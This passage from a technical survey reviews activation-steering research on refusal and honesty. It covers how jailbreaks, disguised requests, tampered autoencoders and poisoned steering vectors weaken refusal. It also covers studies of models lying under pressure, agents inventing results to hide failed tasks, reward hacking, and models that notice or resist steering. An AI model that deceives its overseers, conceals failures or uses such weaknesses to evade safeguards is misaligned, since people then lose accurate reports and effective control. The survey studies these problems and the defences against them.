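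Disguised requests cause a further problem for multiplication. Yeo and colleagues compared harmful requests reworded to look innocent with plainly worded versions that the models refused. The shared refusal features were 73% less active on Gemma and 40% less active on Llama when the disguise worked, but only 18% and 10% less active when it failed. Multiplying the features' activations by a fixed amount therefore raises them least on the requests that most need it. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that an attacker can switch off chosen features by making small changes to a text.

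A fixed clamp avoids this weakness because it sets the feature whether or not the prompt activates it, but for the same reason it affects every harmless request. O'Brien and colleagues got their best balance by clamping only when a separate classifier judged the prompt unsafe. The model then refused 85.9% of harmful Wild Guard prompts and 9.1% of harmless ones, and its maths accuracy was 84.7%. However, the team that built Wild Guard also built the classifier, so it may do less well on other prompts. An attacker can also focus on deceiving the classifier, as with other conditional steering.

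### Backup features

Phi-3 Mini had several features that could each increase refusal, so some might take over when others are removed. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) studied this possibility in the same Gemma and Llama models. For each harmful prompt, the researchers looked for a small set of features whose removal turned a refusal into compliance. They found such a set for 70% of 861 prompts with Llama and 33% with Gemma.

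Many of the features the researchers had to remove were initially inactive (77 of 110 on Llama and 1,656 of 2,538 on Gemma). When they removed only the active features, their success rate fell to 43% on Llama and 12% on Gemma. They concluded that the inactive features turn on and sustain the refusal once the active ones are gone.

When they checked this directly on Llama, 74% of the silent features became active after the others were removed, but nearly all did so on the token that marks the start of the text. Yeo and colleagues had excluded that position from their own analysis because its activations are abnormally large and uninformative, so some of the apparent backups may be side effects of disturbing an unusual token. The Gemma results are better evidence that the backups matter. When the researchers clamped the backups to positive values, Gemma warned that meditation was "potentially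 harmful" and, at higher values, refused to discuss it, while Llama only repeated "no".

Backup features make trained refusal harder to remove one feature at a time, but they also leave a defender who clamps a single feature in control of only part of the mechanism. Clamping more features isn't an easy remedy. When O'Brien and colleagues held both of their best features at 12, refusals of harmless Wild Guard prompts rose to 90.3% and maths accuracy fell to 8.3%.

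### Dependence on the autoencoder

Clamping can only change what the autoencoder captures, and the autoencoder may represent the model poorly. Yeo and colleagues measured how well Gemma's autoencoders, which had been trained on the model before its chat training, could reconstruct the refusal direction. The reconstructed direction had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the original, which rose to 0.98 after further training on conversations.

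A sparse autoencoder can weaken refusal by itself if the defender doesn't add back the part of the activation it fails to reconstruct. Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced activations with their reconstructions without clamping any features. At some layers, the models then complied with more harmful requests even without an attack, up to 12.2% on Gemma 2 9B and 23.9% on Llama 3.1 8B.

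Choosing features from very few prompts adds to the uncertainty. Prakash and colleagues adapted the first step of O'Brien and colleagues' method, selecting features active on several tokens of a harmful prompt, and removed those features. The models then complied with at most 10% (Gemma) and 7% (Llama) of prompts, which shows that activity is a poor guide to what refusal depends on. The test doesn't show that feature 22373 was a bad choice, because it left out the later screening by clamping. Prakash and colleagues also cite earlier work in which autoencoders trained from different random starting points shared only about 30% of their features, so a developer who retrains the autoencoder may have to find and test a refusal feature again.

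Many developers would download an autoencoder instead of training one. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) considers attackers who publish a tampered copy that changes the model's behaviour while feature editing still appears to work.

### Features compared with a difference in means

O'Brien and colleagues did not compare their clamp with a difference-in-means vector. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues made the closest comparison in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026). They took 2,020 pairs of prompts, each with the same harmful request alone and inside a jailbreak, and measured how the autoencoder's features changed on the words of the request. They kept the features that shifted consistently and added the average shift back to undo the jailbreak's effect.

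On all four models tested, clamping the features gave more safety for a given loss of usefulness than applying a difference-in-means vector at the same layer. The advantage held for kinds of jailbreak left out of the training data and for the attack in which another model repeatedly rewrites the request. Clamping also preserved general knowledge, fluency and instruction-following better in 11 of 12 comparisons. The main remaining drawback was that it made the models worse at following instructions.

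The method adds a fixed amount to each feature, though, so it is not a clamp. Because the decoder is linear apart from a constant, all the additions combine into a single vector that the developer can compute in advance, and the running service doesn't need the autoencoder. The result therefore shows that an autoencoder can help find a better steering vector, but it provides little evidence about whether clamping is better than adding.

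Assogba and colleagues needed tens to hundreds of features, and they suggest that earlier work did poorly because it steered only a handful. Careful selection seems to matter as much as the number of features. When they removed both word matching and the statistical filter, safety stayed high but usefulness fell sharply.

Yeo and colleagues compared two ways of removing refusal, using features and ablating the difference-in-means direction, and found that neither consistently had smaller side effects. Gemma's maths accuracy fell from 62.2% to 60.1% with features and to 59.8% with the direction ablated. Llama's score on a science test fell from 81.7% to 77.6% with features but only to 81.1% with the direction ablated.

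### The missing adaptive test

No published test from 2026 or earlier seems to have had an attacker use the model's gradients to optimise prompts against a clamped refusal feature. O'Brien and colleagues' rewriting and multi-turn attacks responded to the steered model's answers, but the attacking model had no information about the clamp and no access to the target's internals.

Saiyed and colleagues came closest, by optimising attacks through an inserted autoencoder with no feature clamped. Across six models, the median success rate of a gradient-based attack was 19.1% with the autoencoder and 55.0% without it. For an attack that searches without gradients, the rates were 9.7% and 19.4%. The autoencoder seems to make effective attack strings harder to find, but perhaps not for an attacker who searches for longer. When the researchers gave the gradient-based attack a larger budget, the success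 rate of strings optimised against the protected Llama model rose from 24% to 64% on the unprotected one. They did not report how well those strings worked on the protected model.

The missing test is technically feasible. The clamped activation still depends on the original one, so gradients pass through the edit and an attacker can search for prompts that work through other features. The test would need to optimise each attack on the clamped model, with increasing attack budgets, and include rewordings as well as nonsense strings. It would also need to measure over-refusal and ability at the same clamp value. One essential control is the same autoencoder with nothing clamped, since Saiyed and colleagues showed that this alone changes attack success. Another is a difference-in-means vector tuned to the same rate of over-refusal. Repeating the test with several separately trained autoencoders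 would show whether the result depended on one feature found by luck.

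## Honesty vectors when the model is pushed to lie

Refusal steering changes whether a model answers a request. Honesty steering is meant to keep the model from saying things it internally represents as false when it does answer. A user can demand a lie, such as a press release denying a known defect, but can change only the text. The model can also lie without being asked, for instance to conceal a failed task, in which case the adversary is the same system that the vector is supposed to control.

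### Truthfulness and honesty

A statement is truthful if it is true, and honest if the speaker believes it. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by comparing a model's statement S, its belief B and the truth T. The model is inaccurate if B differs from T. It lies if S differs from B and it intends the listener to accept S. The paper defines a belief as the answer a model gives consistently when nothing pushes it to lie, so the definition doesn't depend on whether models believe things as people do.

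Suppose a model learned in training that a bridge is open, but the bridge closed last month. If the model tells a driver that the bridge is open, it is honest but wrong. If a hotel instructs it to tell guests that the bridge is closed so that they stay another night, and it obeys, it is lying even though the statement is true.

Researchers fit a truthfulness vector by contrasting a model's activations on true and false statements. These examples need not include the model saying the opposite of what it believes, so the vector may capture how the model represents a claim without affecting whether it reports that claim faithfully. To fit an honesty vector, researchers contrast the model's activations when it answers sincerely with those when it deceives, but the resulting vector cannot correct a sincere mistake.

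Early steering research targeted both truthfulness and honesty. In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained classifiers to tell true answers from false ones, then shifted selected activations in the direction associated with true answers. In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Zou and colleagues compared activations when the model was instructed to be honest with those when it was instructed to be dishonest, which is closer to what a safeguard against lying needs.

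A benchmark meant to measure honesty can end up measuring accuracy instead. Ren and colleagues found that, across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure tended to fall (−0.60). A developer who measures only accuracy could therefore report that a model has become more honest when it has not.

### Measuring lies under pressure

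MASK contains 1,500 examples, each built around a checkable claim. One prompt puts the model in a situation where honesty conflicts with another goal, such as writing persuasive copy for an employer. Separate neutral prompts ask about the same claim several times to establish what the model believes. A second model identifies which version of the claim each answer supports, and a program compares the answer given under pressure with the model's belief. The automatic labels agreed with human labels 86.4% of the time.

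The benchmark counts only explicit falsehoods as lies, so it misses deception by omission. It doesn't count evasive answers as lies either, and because the honesty score is one minus the rate of lying, a model can raise its score by giving them.

Ren and colleagues also tried a method from representation engineering that trains small additions to the weights to move the model's activations towards their honest versions. It raised the honesty scores of two Llama-2 models by 6.6 and 13.1 points. Asking for honesty in the system prompt raised them by 12.2 and 8.8 points, so at that stage steering had no clear advantage over an instruction.

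### Three ways to steer towards honesty

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, got much larger gains. Their training data consisted of 50 scenarios in which the model has made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. Each scenario had an honest and a dishonest version that differed only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. They trained a linear classifier to separate the activations from the two versions, which gave them a direction r and a boundary m between typical honest and dishonest components along r. On Llama, r was close to the difference between the mean activations of the two versions.

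They compared three edits:

- Fixed addition adds αr to every activation.
- Target steering acts only if the component is below m, and then sets it to a chosen value s on the honest side.
- Mirror steering also acts only below m, and adds 2α(m − r·h)r. With α = 1 this reflects the component across the boundary, and larger values push it further.

Suppose the boundary is 3, the target is 6, the fixed addition is 4, and mirror steering uses α = 1.

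| Component before | Fixed addition | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 2.8 | 6.8 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

Mirror steering barely changes activations just below the boundary, while target steering moves them all the way to 6. This difference affected the models' other abilities.

The first two rows of the next table show results on 112 new scenarios of the same type as the training data. In these runs, the system prompt instructed the model to deceive. A judge model scored honesty and coherence from 0 to 100. With an honest system prompt and no steering, Llama scored 93 for honesty and 95 for coherence.

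| | No steering | Fixed addition | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, told to deceive (Llama-3.3-70B) | 24 | 75 | 77 | 62 |
| Coherence, told to deceive (Llama-3.3-70B) | 94 | 89 | 87 | 89 |
| MASK honesty (Llama-3.3-70B) | 53.6% | 77.1% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| MMLU accuracy (Llama-3.3-70B) | 82.2% | about 69% | 65.8% | 78.9% |
| MASK honesty (Qwen3.6-27B) | 63.2% | 78.8% | 78.4% | 76.0% |

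The loss of coherence was small, partly because Herbster and colleagues chose only settings that kept at least 90% of the honest baseline's coherence. They used the same settings on MASK, so the gains there do not come from tuning on the benchmark. The gains were largest when the lie concerned a well-known fact or one stated in the prompt, and smaller in scenarios further from the training data, such as inventing statistics. If evasions counted as honest here too, they may explain part of the improvement.

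On Llama, target steering achieved the best MASK score but also did the most damage to general knowledge. Herbster and colleagues traced the damage to ordinary text, whose activations on Llama often lie near or below the honesty boundary. Target steering moves every activation below its target up to that target, even when the text is not dishonest. Qwen did not have this problem, and target steering lowered its MMLU accuracy by only about 0.6 points. Mirror steering is therefore the safer choice on Llama, although it restored less honesty when the system prompt demanded deception.

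Much of the effect depended on steering the prompt as well as the answer. Under the deceptive system prompt, honesty reached 62 to 77 when the researchers edited every token, but only 38 to 42 when they edited just the tokens that Llama generated. They suggest that steering the prompt weakens the deceptive instruction before the model starts to answer. If so, the method would help when someone tells the model to lie, but it may help less when the model lies without being told to.

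Herbster and colleagues acknowledge that prompting or fine-tuning outperformed steering in two earlier evaluations, and attribute their own better results to more specific training data and a careful choice of where to steer. Their MASK comparison has no baseline with an honesty instruction in the system prompt, so it doesn't show whether steering now works better than a good instruction.

### Pressure is different from an attack

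MASK is a static test. Its prompts pressure a model to lie, but they were not written to defeat an honesty vector. Le and Le's rewording tests suggest that an adaptive attacker could weaken some vectors with even small changes in wording.

Herbster and colleagues ran a test somewhat closer to persistent questioning, using five-turn conversations. The system prompt told the model to admit as little as possible about a failure, and a simulated user asked about one concealed part of it at a time. Omissions counted as dishonest in this test, and all three methods brought honesty close to the level of the honest baseline. This shows that steering can last through a conversation, but the simulated user was trying to get the truth out of the model, so the test doesn't show that steering withstands someone trying to defeat it.

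Target and mirror steering share a weakness with conditional steering of refusal. An attacker could look for a prompt that makes the model lie while its activations stay above the boundary. Fixed addition doesn't have this weakness, but a strong enough prompt could outweigh its effect. Herbster and colleagues did not optimise either kind of attack, so their results can't be used to estimate how hard one would be.

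### Agents that hide their failures

An agent may have a reason to deceive even when nobody asks it to. If a tool is broken or a file is missing, the agent can report the problem, or invent a result and present the task as finished. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, studied this in Qwen3-14B. They trained a detector on the model's activations from the steps before the model admitted or concealed the failure. The detector distinguished runs that would turn out honest from those that would turn out deceptive, scoring 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

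They then steered only the runs that the detector flagged, adding the difference in means between honest and deceptive runs at every layer. Of 500 test runs, half honest and half deceptive by design, the detector flagged 264. Honest outcomes rose from 50.0% to 71.6% and deceptive ones fell from 50.0% to 27.0%. The remaining runs were invalid.

| Runs without steering | Flagged | Honest after steering | Deceptive after steering | Invalid |
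|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 deceptive | 216 | 121 | 88 | 7 |
| 250 honest | 48 | 35 | 13 | 0 |

The detector missed 34 deceptive runs. That leaves 135 deceptive outcomes, and in 88 of them the detector worked but the vector did not change the result. Making the vector even stronger reduced deception but produced more invalid runs. Li and colleagues also picked the strength that gave the most honest outcomes on the full test set, so the gain might be smaller on new tasks.

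The 13 honest runs that became deceptive would matter more in ordinary use, where deception is probably less common than in a balanced test. If 50 of 1,000 runs would otherwise be deceptive, steering at the rates in this experiment would prevent about 26 deceptive outcomes and cause about 49. It would prevent more than it caused only if roughly one run in ten or more would otherwise be deceptive. This estimate is rough because it rests on 13 cases, but it suggests that a steering system of this kind needs a very low rate of false alarms.

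Detectors can also do worse on unfamiliar tasks. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuned lie detectors barely beat prompted models in situations unlike their training data. Li and colleagues used a different type of detector, but they tested it on the same five types of task they had trained it on.

Herbster and colleagues tested their vector in a game called Among Us, in which two impostors win by deceiving the other players. Steering the impostors towards honesty raised the other players' win rate from 49% to 95% with target steering and to 80% with mirror steering. The researchers attribute the increase to honesty because they consider both methods harmless to the model's abilities. However, target steering had lowered the same Llama model's MMLU score by 16 points, so some of the impostors' extra losses with that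 method may reflect worse play, and the mirror result is better evidence that honesty caused the increase.

The new vector was also tested on models that other researchers had trained to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. An automated investigator uncovered the behaviour in 83% to 91% of cases with the new vector, 42% to 44% without steering, and 35% to 39% with an older honesty vector. The choice of training examples for the vector therefore seems to matter a great deal. These models had been trained to withhold a confession but not to withstand steering, so they are a weaker test than a model that had learned to do both.

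Models trained to lie are also an imperfect test of honesty. Cooney, Africa and Irving found in *Did you lie?* that many such models do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. If training has changed a model's belief along with its answer, the answer is false but honest, so there is no lie for an honesty vector to correct.

### Lies that vary from story to story

A vector can reduce dishonesty on average and still fail in particular situations. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task without doing what the task's designers wanted, for instance by writing code that recognises the test cases. The researchers derived a direction from the difference between reasoning in which Qwen3.5-27B moved towards such a hack and reasoning in which it declined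 one.

To see whether this direction also affected lying, they steered the model while it wrote short stories. In each story, someone asks the main character a direct question that the character can't answer honestly without bad consequences. The table shows the share of stories in which the character lied, out of 20 stories per cell.

| What the question is about | Strongest steering away from hacking | No steering | Strongest steering towards hacking |
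|---|---|---|---|
| An exaggerated résumé | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| A broken stereo | 25% | 45% | 90% |
| A missed school play | 10% | 15% | 35% |
| A loaf of bread | 10% | 35% | 70% |
| A scraped car | 20% | 15% | 40% |
| A gift sweater | 5% | 20% | 20% |

This is indirect evidence about honesty steering, because the vector represents reward hacking and a model can honestly write a story about a liar. The results still show how much the effect of one vector can depend on the situation.

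Some of the variation is chance. With 20 stories per cell, a single story changes the rate by five percentage points. For the stereo story, the 90% interval is 28% to 63% around the 45% rate and 13% to 43% around the 25% rate. The intervals for the résumé story also overlap, so neither the fall in one story nor the rise in the other is reliable alone. Reliably distinguishing rates of 45% and 25% would take about 90 stories per cell. Averaged over all six stories, steering away from hacking lowered the lying rate from 33% to 27%, which could also be chance. Steering towards hacking raised it from 33% to 56%, which is very unlikely to be chance.

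But chance probably doesn't explain everything. Meek and colleagues tested nine steering strengths, and in the stories about the bread and the stereo, lying rose fairly steadily as they steered towards hacking (rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.89). In the résumé story, steering strength and lying were almost unrelated (0.07). Someone who wants the model to lie can choose the situation, and would probably choose one like the résumé story. Developers who test an honesty vector should therefore report results for each scenario as well as the average, with enough samples to tell a real failure from bad luck.

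### Models that notice or resist steering

A model with reasons to deceive might resist an honesty vector. To do so deliberately, it would have to detect that something had changed its activations and then counteract the effect. Researchers have studied these two abilities separately, mostly using vectors for arbitrary concepts.

Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) found that some models can notice and correctly name a concept that researchers have injected into their activations, but only in certain conditions. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports moderate detection rates with no false alarms, and finds that the ability comes from the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Ablating refusal directions improved detection by about 50%, which suggests that models can detect more than they normally report.

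Training can make detection far more reliable. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven models to report injected vectors. The best model detected 95.5% of concepts it had not seen in training and named 71.2% of them, again with no false alarms. Before the training, no model detected more than 8.1%. But the models had learned to recognise only a family of directions, and they detected almost none of the vectors from other methods that pointed in quite different directions.

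Noticing the vectors did not help the models resist them. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five of the models towards wrong answers to factual questions, the trained versions gave the intended wrong answer 4.3 to 25.4 percentage points more often than the originals. This was partly because strong steering made some original models incoherent, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. The fine-tuning may also have weakened the models' existing safeguards. The researchers had not trained the models to resist steering, so this result does not rule out a model that learns both to notice it and to resist it.

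Models sometimes resist steering without special training. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models towards subjects unrelated to the question. In 3.8% of trials, Llama-3.3-70B interrupted itself with a remark such as "wait, that's not right" and then gave a better answer while still being steered. Four smaller models did this in fewer than 1% of trials, and unsteered models never did.

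The model may not need to detect the vector to correct itself. When the researchers gave an unsteered copy the beginning of one of these off-topic answers, it corrected itself even more often, so reading the off-topic text was enough to prompt a correction. After correcting itself, the steered model stayed on topic better than it did when the researchers supplied an on-topic opening of the same length, so the recent on-topic text accounts for only about half of the recovery.

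The 3.8% rate is mildly reassuring for honesty steering. Herbster and colleagues raised MASK honesty to 81.2% on the same model, Llama-3.3-70B, so whatever resistance it has did not prevent a large gain. The model also has less to correct in an honest answer than in a sudden change of subject, unless it has a goal that the honest answer defeats. McKenzie and colleagues did not test honesty vectors and describe that question as open.

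They found that a prompt can strengthen the resistance. When instructed to watch for digressions and return to the subject, Llama successfully corrected itself in 14.8% of trials. The researchers see this as a possible defence against harmful steering but warn that a model cannot distinguish harmful steering from helpful steering. If the effect extends to honesty vectors, a user who wants a lie could use a prompt to strengthen the model's resistance to the vector, without access to its activations.

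## Steering vectors that weaken refusal

Developers also steer models for reasons unrelated to safety, such as getting answers in a fixed format or a different tone. Such a vector can unintentionally make a model easier to jailbreak. The vector may point partly against the refusal direction, or it may push the activations so far from their usual values that the model's refusal training no longer works.

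### Overlap and unfamiliar activations

Cosine similarity measures the overlap between a steering vector v and the refusal direction r:

cos(v, r) = (v·r) / (‖v‖ ‖r‖)

If r = (0.6, 0.8), as before, and a developer's formatting vector is v = (3, −4), which has length 5, then v·r = 1.8 − 3.2 = −1.4, and the cosine is −1.4 ÷ 5 = −0.28. The two vectors are much closer to perpendicular than to opposite, but adding v still lowers the component along r by 1.4.

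Suppose the model refuses when that component is above 4. The steering vector lowers the component for a plainly worded harmful request from 5.8 to 4.4, so the model still refuses. A weak jailbreak alone lowers it from 5.8 to 5, which also fails. Together they lower it to 3.6, and the model complies. A developer who tested the vector only on plainly worded harmful requests would miss this failure.

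A vector can also weaken refusal without any overlap. Safety training teaches a model to refuse on the kinds of activations that prompts produce. A large vector can create activations that no prompt would, and later layers may then fail to produce a refusal even when the model has recognised the harm. *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that even small internal disturbances can make safety-trained models give unsafe answers. In the same study, training for robustness changed which layer was most vulnerable.

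### Ordinary vectors that change jailbreak success

The best evidence for overlap comes from Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. They computed difference-in-means vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, and used them to steer six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They gave the models 100 harmful requests, both alone and inside two simple jailbreak templates. Depending on the trait, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50.

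Without a template, the change was typically less than 15 points, which fits the example above. Qwen 14B was one of the exceptions. It complied with 4% of the plain requests before steering and 42% when steered towards self-awareness. Adding a simple jailbreak raised the rate to 80%, though the jailbreak alone may account for part of that.

The effect of steering towards a trait was hard to predict from the trait's name. Steering towards sycophancy generally made jailbreaks more successful, as one might expect, but steering towards coordination with other AI systems made them less successful. A vector for opposing LGBTQ rights also made the models harder to jailbreak, but it sharply increased refusals of harmless requests.

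Cosine similarity with the refusal direction was a much better predictor. It explained 85% to 91% of the variation in how strongly each vector affected jailbreak success in five of the six models, but only 2% in the smallest, Qwen 3B. These figures come from the template that gave the clearest results, and each is based on a small number of vectors.

Li and colleagues then removed the refusal component from each vector before adding it. The average change in attack success shrank by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model, which suggests that overlap with the refusal direction does not cause most of the effect. Vectors that point against the measured refusal direction probably also disturb other parts of the refusal mechanism, which would explain why the cosine still predicts which vectors are risky.

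Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, studied two vectors that a developer might deploy. One made models more willing to answer, and the other made them write in JSON, a structured data format. On Gemma 7B, the first reduced refusals of harmless prompts from 18% to 1%, and the second raised the share of valid JSON from 69% to 81%. But the steered models were also easier to jailbreak, with attack success exceeding 80% in some tests, even though the attackers could only send text and had no control over the vector.

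The compliance vector is close to a refusal vector with its sign reversed, so its effect is unsurprising. The JSON vector is more worrying because its training data had nothing to do with refusal. Xiong and colleagues found that steering moved the activations of harmful requests towards those of harmless ones and changed the first few words of the answer more than the rest. A model that starts with a structured answer instead of an apology is more likely to finish it.

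### Random directions and harmless-looking features

In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to the refusal direction, so steering with one tests whether refusal can be weakened even when the vector barely overlaps with that direction. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) steered each of three models with 1,000 random directions, and also steered Llama 3.1 8B with 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder. They used 100 harmful requests, all of which the unsteered models refused.

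Steering in random directions raised compliance from zero to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the request. Compliance averaged 4.6% on Llama and 3.8% on Qwen2.5 7B. Autoencoder features also averaged 4.6% on Llama, but in a closer comparison on a single request, they raised compliance by one to four points more than random directions did. The vectors were large compared with the activations. Even so, random steering at the strength used on Llama lowered its MMLU accuracy by less than 1%, so a test of general ability would not have revealed the problem.

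The 30 most harmful features had an average cosine similarity of only 0.027 with the refusal direction. Two random vectors in Llama's 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in magnitude, so there was little overlap to explain why steering with these features weakened refusal. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that steering interferes with the nonlinear processing that produces refusals, but they did not trace that processing. They also compared the features with only one refusal direction.

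The most harmful features had innocent labels, such as brand identity, modal verbs and providing a list of options. A label describes the text that normally activates a feature, so it doesn't show how forcing the feature on will affect the model's response to a harmful request. The researchers got harmful answers from Llama by using the brand-identity feature at a public steering service's default strength. Some answers opened with a disclaimer or presented the content as fiction, so a developer who searched only for cautious phrases could mistake them for refusals.

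Of the 1,000 features, 817 made the model comply with at least one request, which is roughly what to expect when the average feature works on four or five requests out of 100. Each feature worked on different requests, which is a more serious problem for developers than the high count. Even the most harmful feature worked on only 35, and success in one category of harm did little to predict success in the others.

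A short safety test can easily miss a steering vector that weakens refusal. If steering with a feature makes the model comply with 5% of harmful requests, the feature has about a 60% chance of passing a test of ten randomly chosen requests. A developer would need about 59 requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Someone who controls the steering can also choose harmful directions, and Korznikov and colleagues found that combining several weak ones could produce a vector that makes the model comply with many more requests.

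### Predicting which vectors are risky

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) found that a vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction did not predict its effect on refusal, so rejecting vectors that point against that direction is not a reliable substitute for these tests. Ong, Sim and colleagues steered three models with about 50 vectors each and used another model to score the answers for 67 behaviours. Between a third and a half of the vector-behaviour pairs they tested showed a significant side effect. Cosine similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in these effects, so a low similarity is not evidence that a vector is safe.

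One reason is that cosine similarity is the same in both directions, but side effects can differ. Steering a small Gemma model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. In 18% to 26% of pairs with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs.

Li and colleagues measured something different from Ong and colleagues, so these results don't necessarily contradict the strong correlation that Li and colleagues found. Li and colleagues counted successful jailbreaks for a few trait vectors, some of which clearly overlapped with refusal. Ong and colleagues scored many more vectors on prompts that were at most borderline harmful. A strongly negative cosine is therefore a good reason to distrust a vector, but a cosine near zero is only weak evidence that it is safe, as the autoencoder features show.

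Ong and colleagues propose a forecast that needs no steered answers. They learn from ordinary text how activations change between the layer where the vector is added and a later layer. They use this to estimate the vector's form at the later layer, then compare that estimate with a direction that detects the behaviour of interest. The forecast gave the correct sign for 68% to 78% of its strongest predicted effects. Cosine similarity was correct for 66% to 75% of its own strongest predictions, a difference within the margin of error. The forecast can help a developer decide which behaviours to test first, but it can't replace the tests.

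### Reducing over-refusal

Vectors that reduce over-refusal are especially risky because the developer wants to weaken some refusals and keep others. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé tested five ways of getting four models to answer harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. To protect justified refusals, they included examples of the model refusing harmful requests in the data for four of the methods. The fifth method, partial orthogonalisation, makes the vector for needless refusals perpendicular to the direction for justified ones, then ablates the resulting vector.

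The vectors passed the usual checks. Most methods made the models answer more of the harmless questions, with little change in fluency, knowledge or maths. The models mostly kept refusing plain harmful requests. The researchers then put each of 25 known jailbreak prompts in front of each of 100 harmful requests, giving 2,500 combinations. The table shows safety scores, where 1 means a separate classifier found no harmful answers.

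| Model and type of request | Unsteered | Difference in means | Partial orthogonalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, plain | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, jailbreak | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, plain | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, jailbreak | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, plain | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, jailbreak | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 2 2B, plain | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
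| Gemma 2 2B, jailbreak | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

On Gemma, the difference-in-means vector slightly improved safety on plain requests but lowered it by 0.16 on jailbreaks. Partial orthogonalisation preserved or improved safety on plain requests in three of the four models, but lowered robustness to jailbreaks in all four. The other three methods also lowered jailbreak robustness on every model.

Goyal and Daumé plotted the activations and found that harmful requests inside jailbreaks lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful requests did. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer requests in that region therefore also makes it more willing to answer the disguised harmful ones. The plot shows only the two main directions of variation, so the model might still separate disguised harmful requests from harmless ones in some other way. The jailbreaks were also static.

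### Side effects on other behaviour

A vector can accidentally change other behaviours as well as refusal. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 18 datasets covering nine areas, including refusal, bias, hallucination, social behaviour and moral judgement. They used five steering methods on three small models to remove refusal, reduce hallucination or reduce bias, then measured what else changed.

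Their summary measure, entanglement, is the root mean square of the changes on the datasets that the steering did not target:

entanglement = √(average of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

If four scores change by 0, 0, 0 and 20 points, entanglement is 10, whereas the plain average is 5. Because the formula squares the changes, it gives extra weight to a large change in one area, but it also treats improvements and losses alike.

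Reasoning hardly changed, with average entanglement below 2%. Social behaviour, which includes flattering users and prolonging conversations unnecessarily, was the most vulnerable, with losses of up to 76%. Removing refusal lowered scores on everyday moral judgement by up to 26%, though it had almost no effect on some models. With vectors meant to reduce hallucination, agreement with left-leaning political statements rose by up to 28% on one model and fell by up to 25% on another.

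A vector meant to stop Llama 3.1 8B from contradicting the text it was given also partially jailbroke the model and made it more biased and worse at moral judgement. This happened even with conditional steering, which usually reduced side effects but did not eliminate them. The benchmark tests refusal with plain harmful requests, so it could also miss the kind of damage that Goyal and Daumé found.

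### Altered steering data

Developers can download steering vectors, or the paired texts used to compute them, instead of making their own. This creates a supply-chain risk, because someone could publish a vector that works as described but also weakens refusal. Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, showed that altering 4% to 6% of the tokens in the texts is enough to produce such vectors. The altered vectors gave attack success rates of 20% to 55% on harmful requests, 19 to 51 percentage points higher than vectors from the original texts.

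Across eight combinations of a model and a harmless purpose, such as writing answers in bold or in Spanish, the altered vectors generally worked about as well as the originals. A user who tried one on ordinary prompts would therefore have no reason to suspect it. Recomputing the vector from the published texts wouldn't expose the change either, because the texts themselves were altered. A language model that audited the altered texts flagged fewer than 2% of them.

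Checking the vector's direction worked much better. The original vectors had a cosine similarity of at most 0.10 in size with the reverse of the refusal direction, compared with 0.22 to 0.59 for the altered ones. A user who has computed the refusal direction can also remove that component:

v′ = v − (r·v)r

For the formatting vector (3, −4) in the earlier example, this gives (3.84, −2.88), which is perpendicular to r and has length 4.8, down from 5. In the experiments, the repair closed an average of about 82% of the gap in attack success between altered and original vectors. It changed how reliably the vectors served their stated purpose by at most nine percentage points, and it barely affected the original vectors.

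Another test involved an attacker who knows that users will reject vectors with a high cosine. When the altered vector's cosine had to stay below a set limit, the attacker regained at most 9% of the lost attack success. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one model and one purpose. The attacker also still tried to align the vector with the same refusal direction, so the test does not show what happens if the attacker tries to weaken refusal another way.

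### Whether the repair is enough

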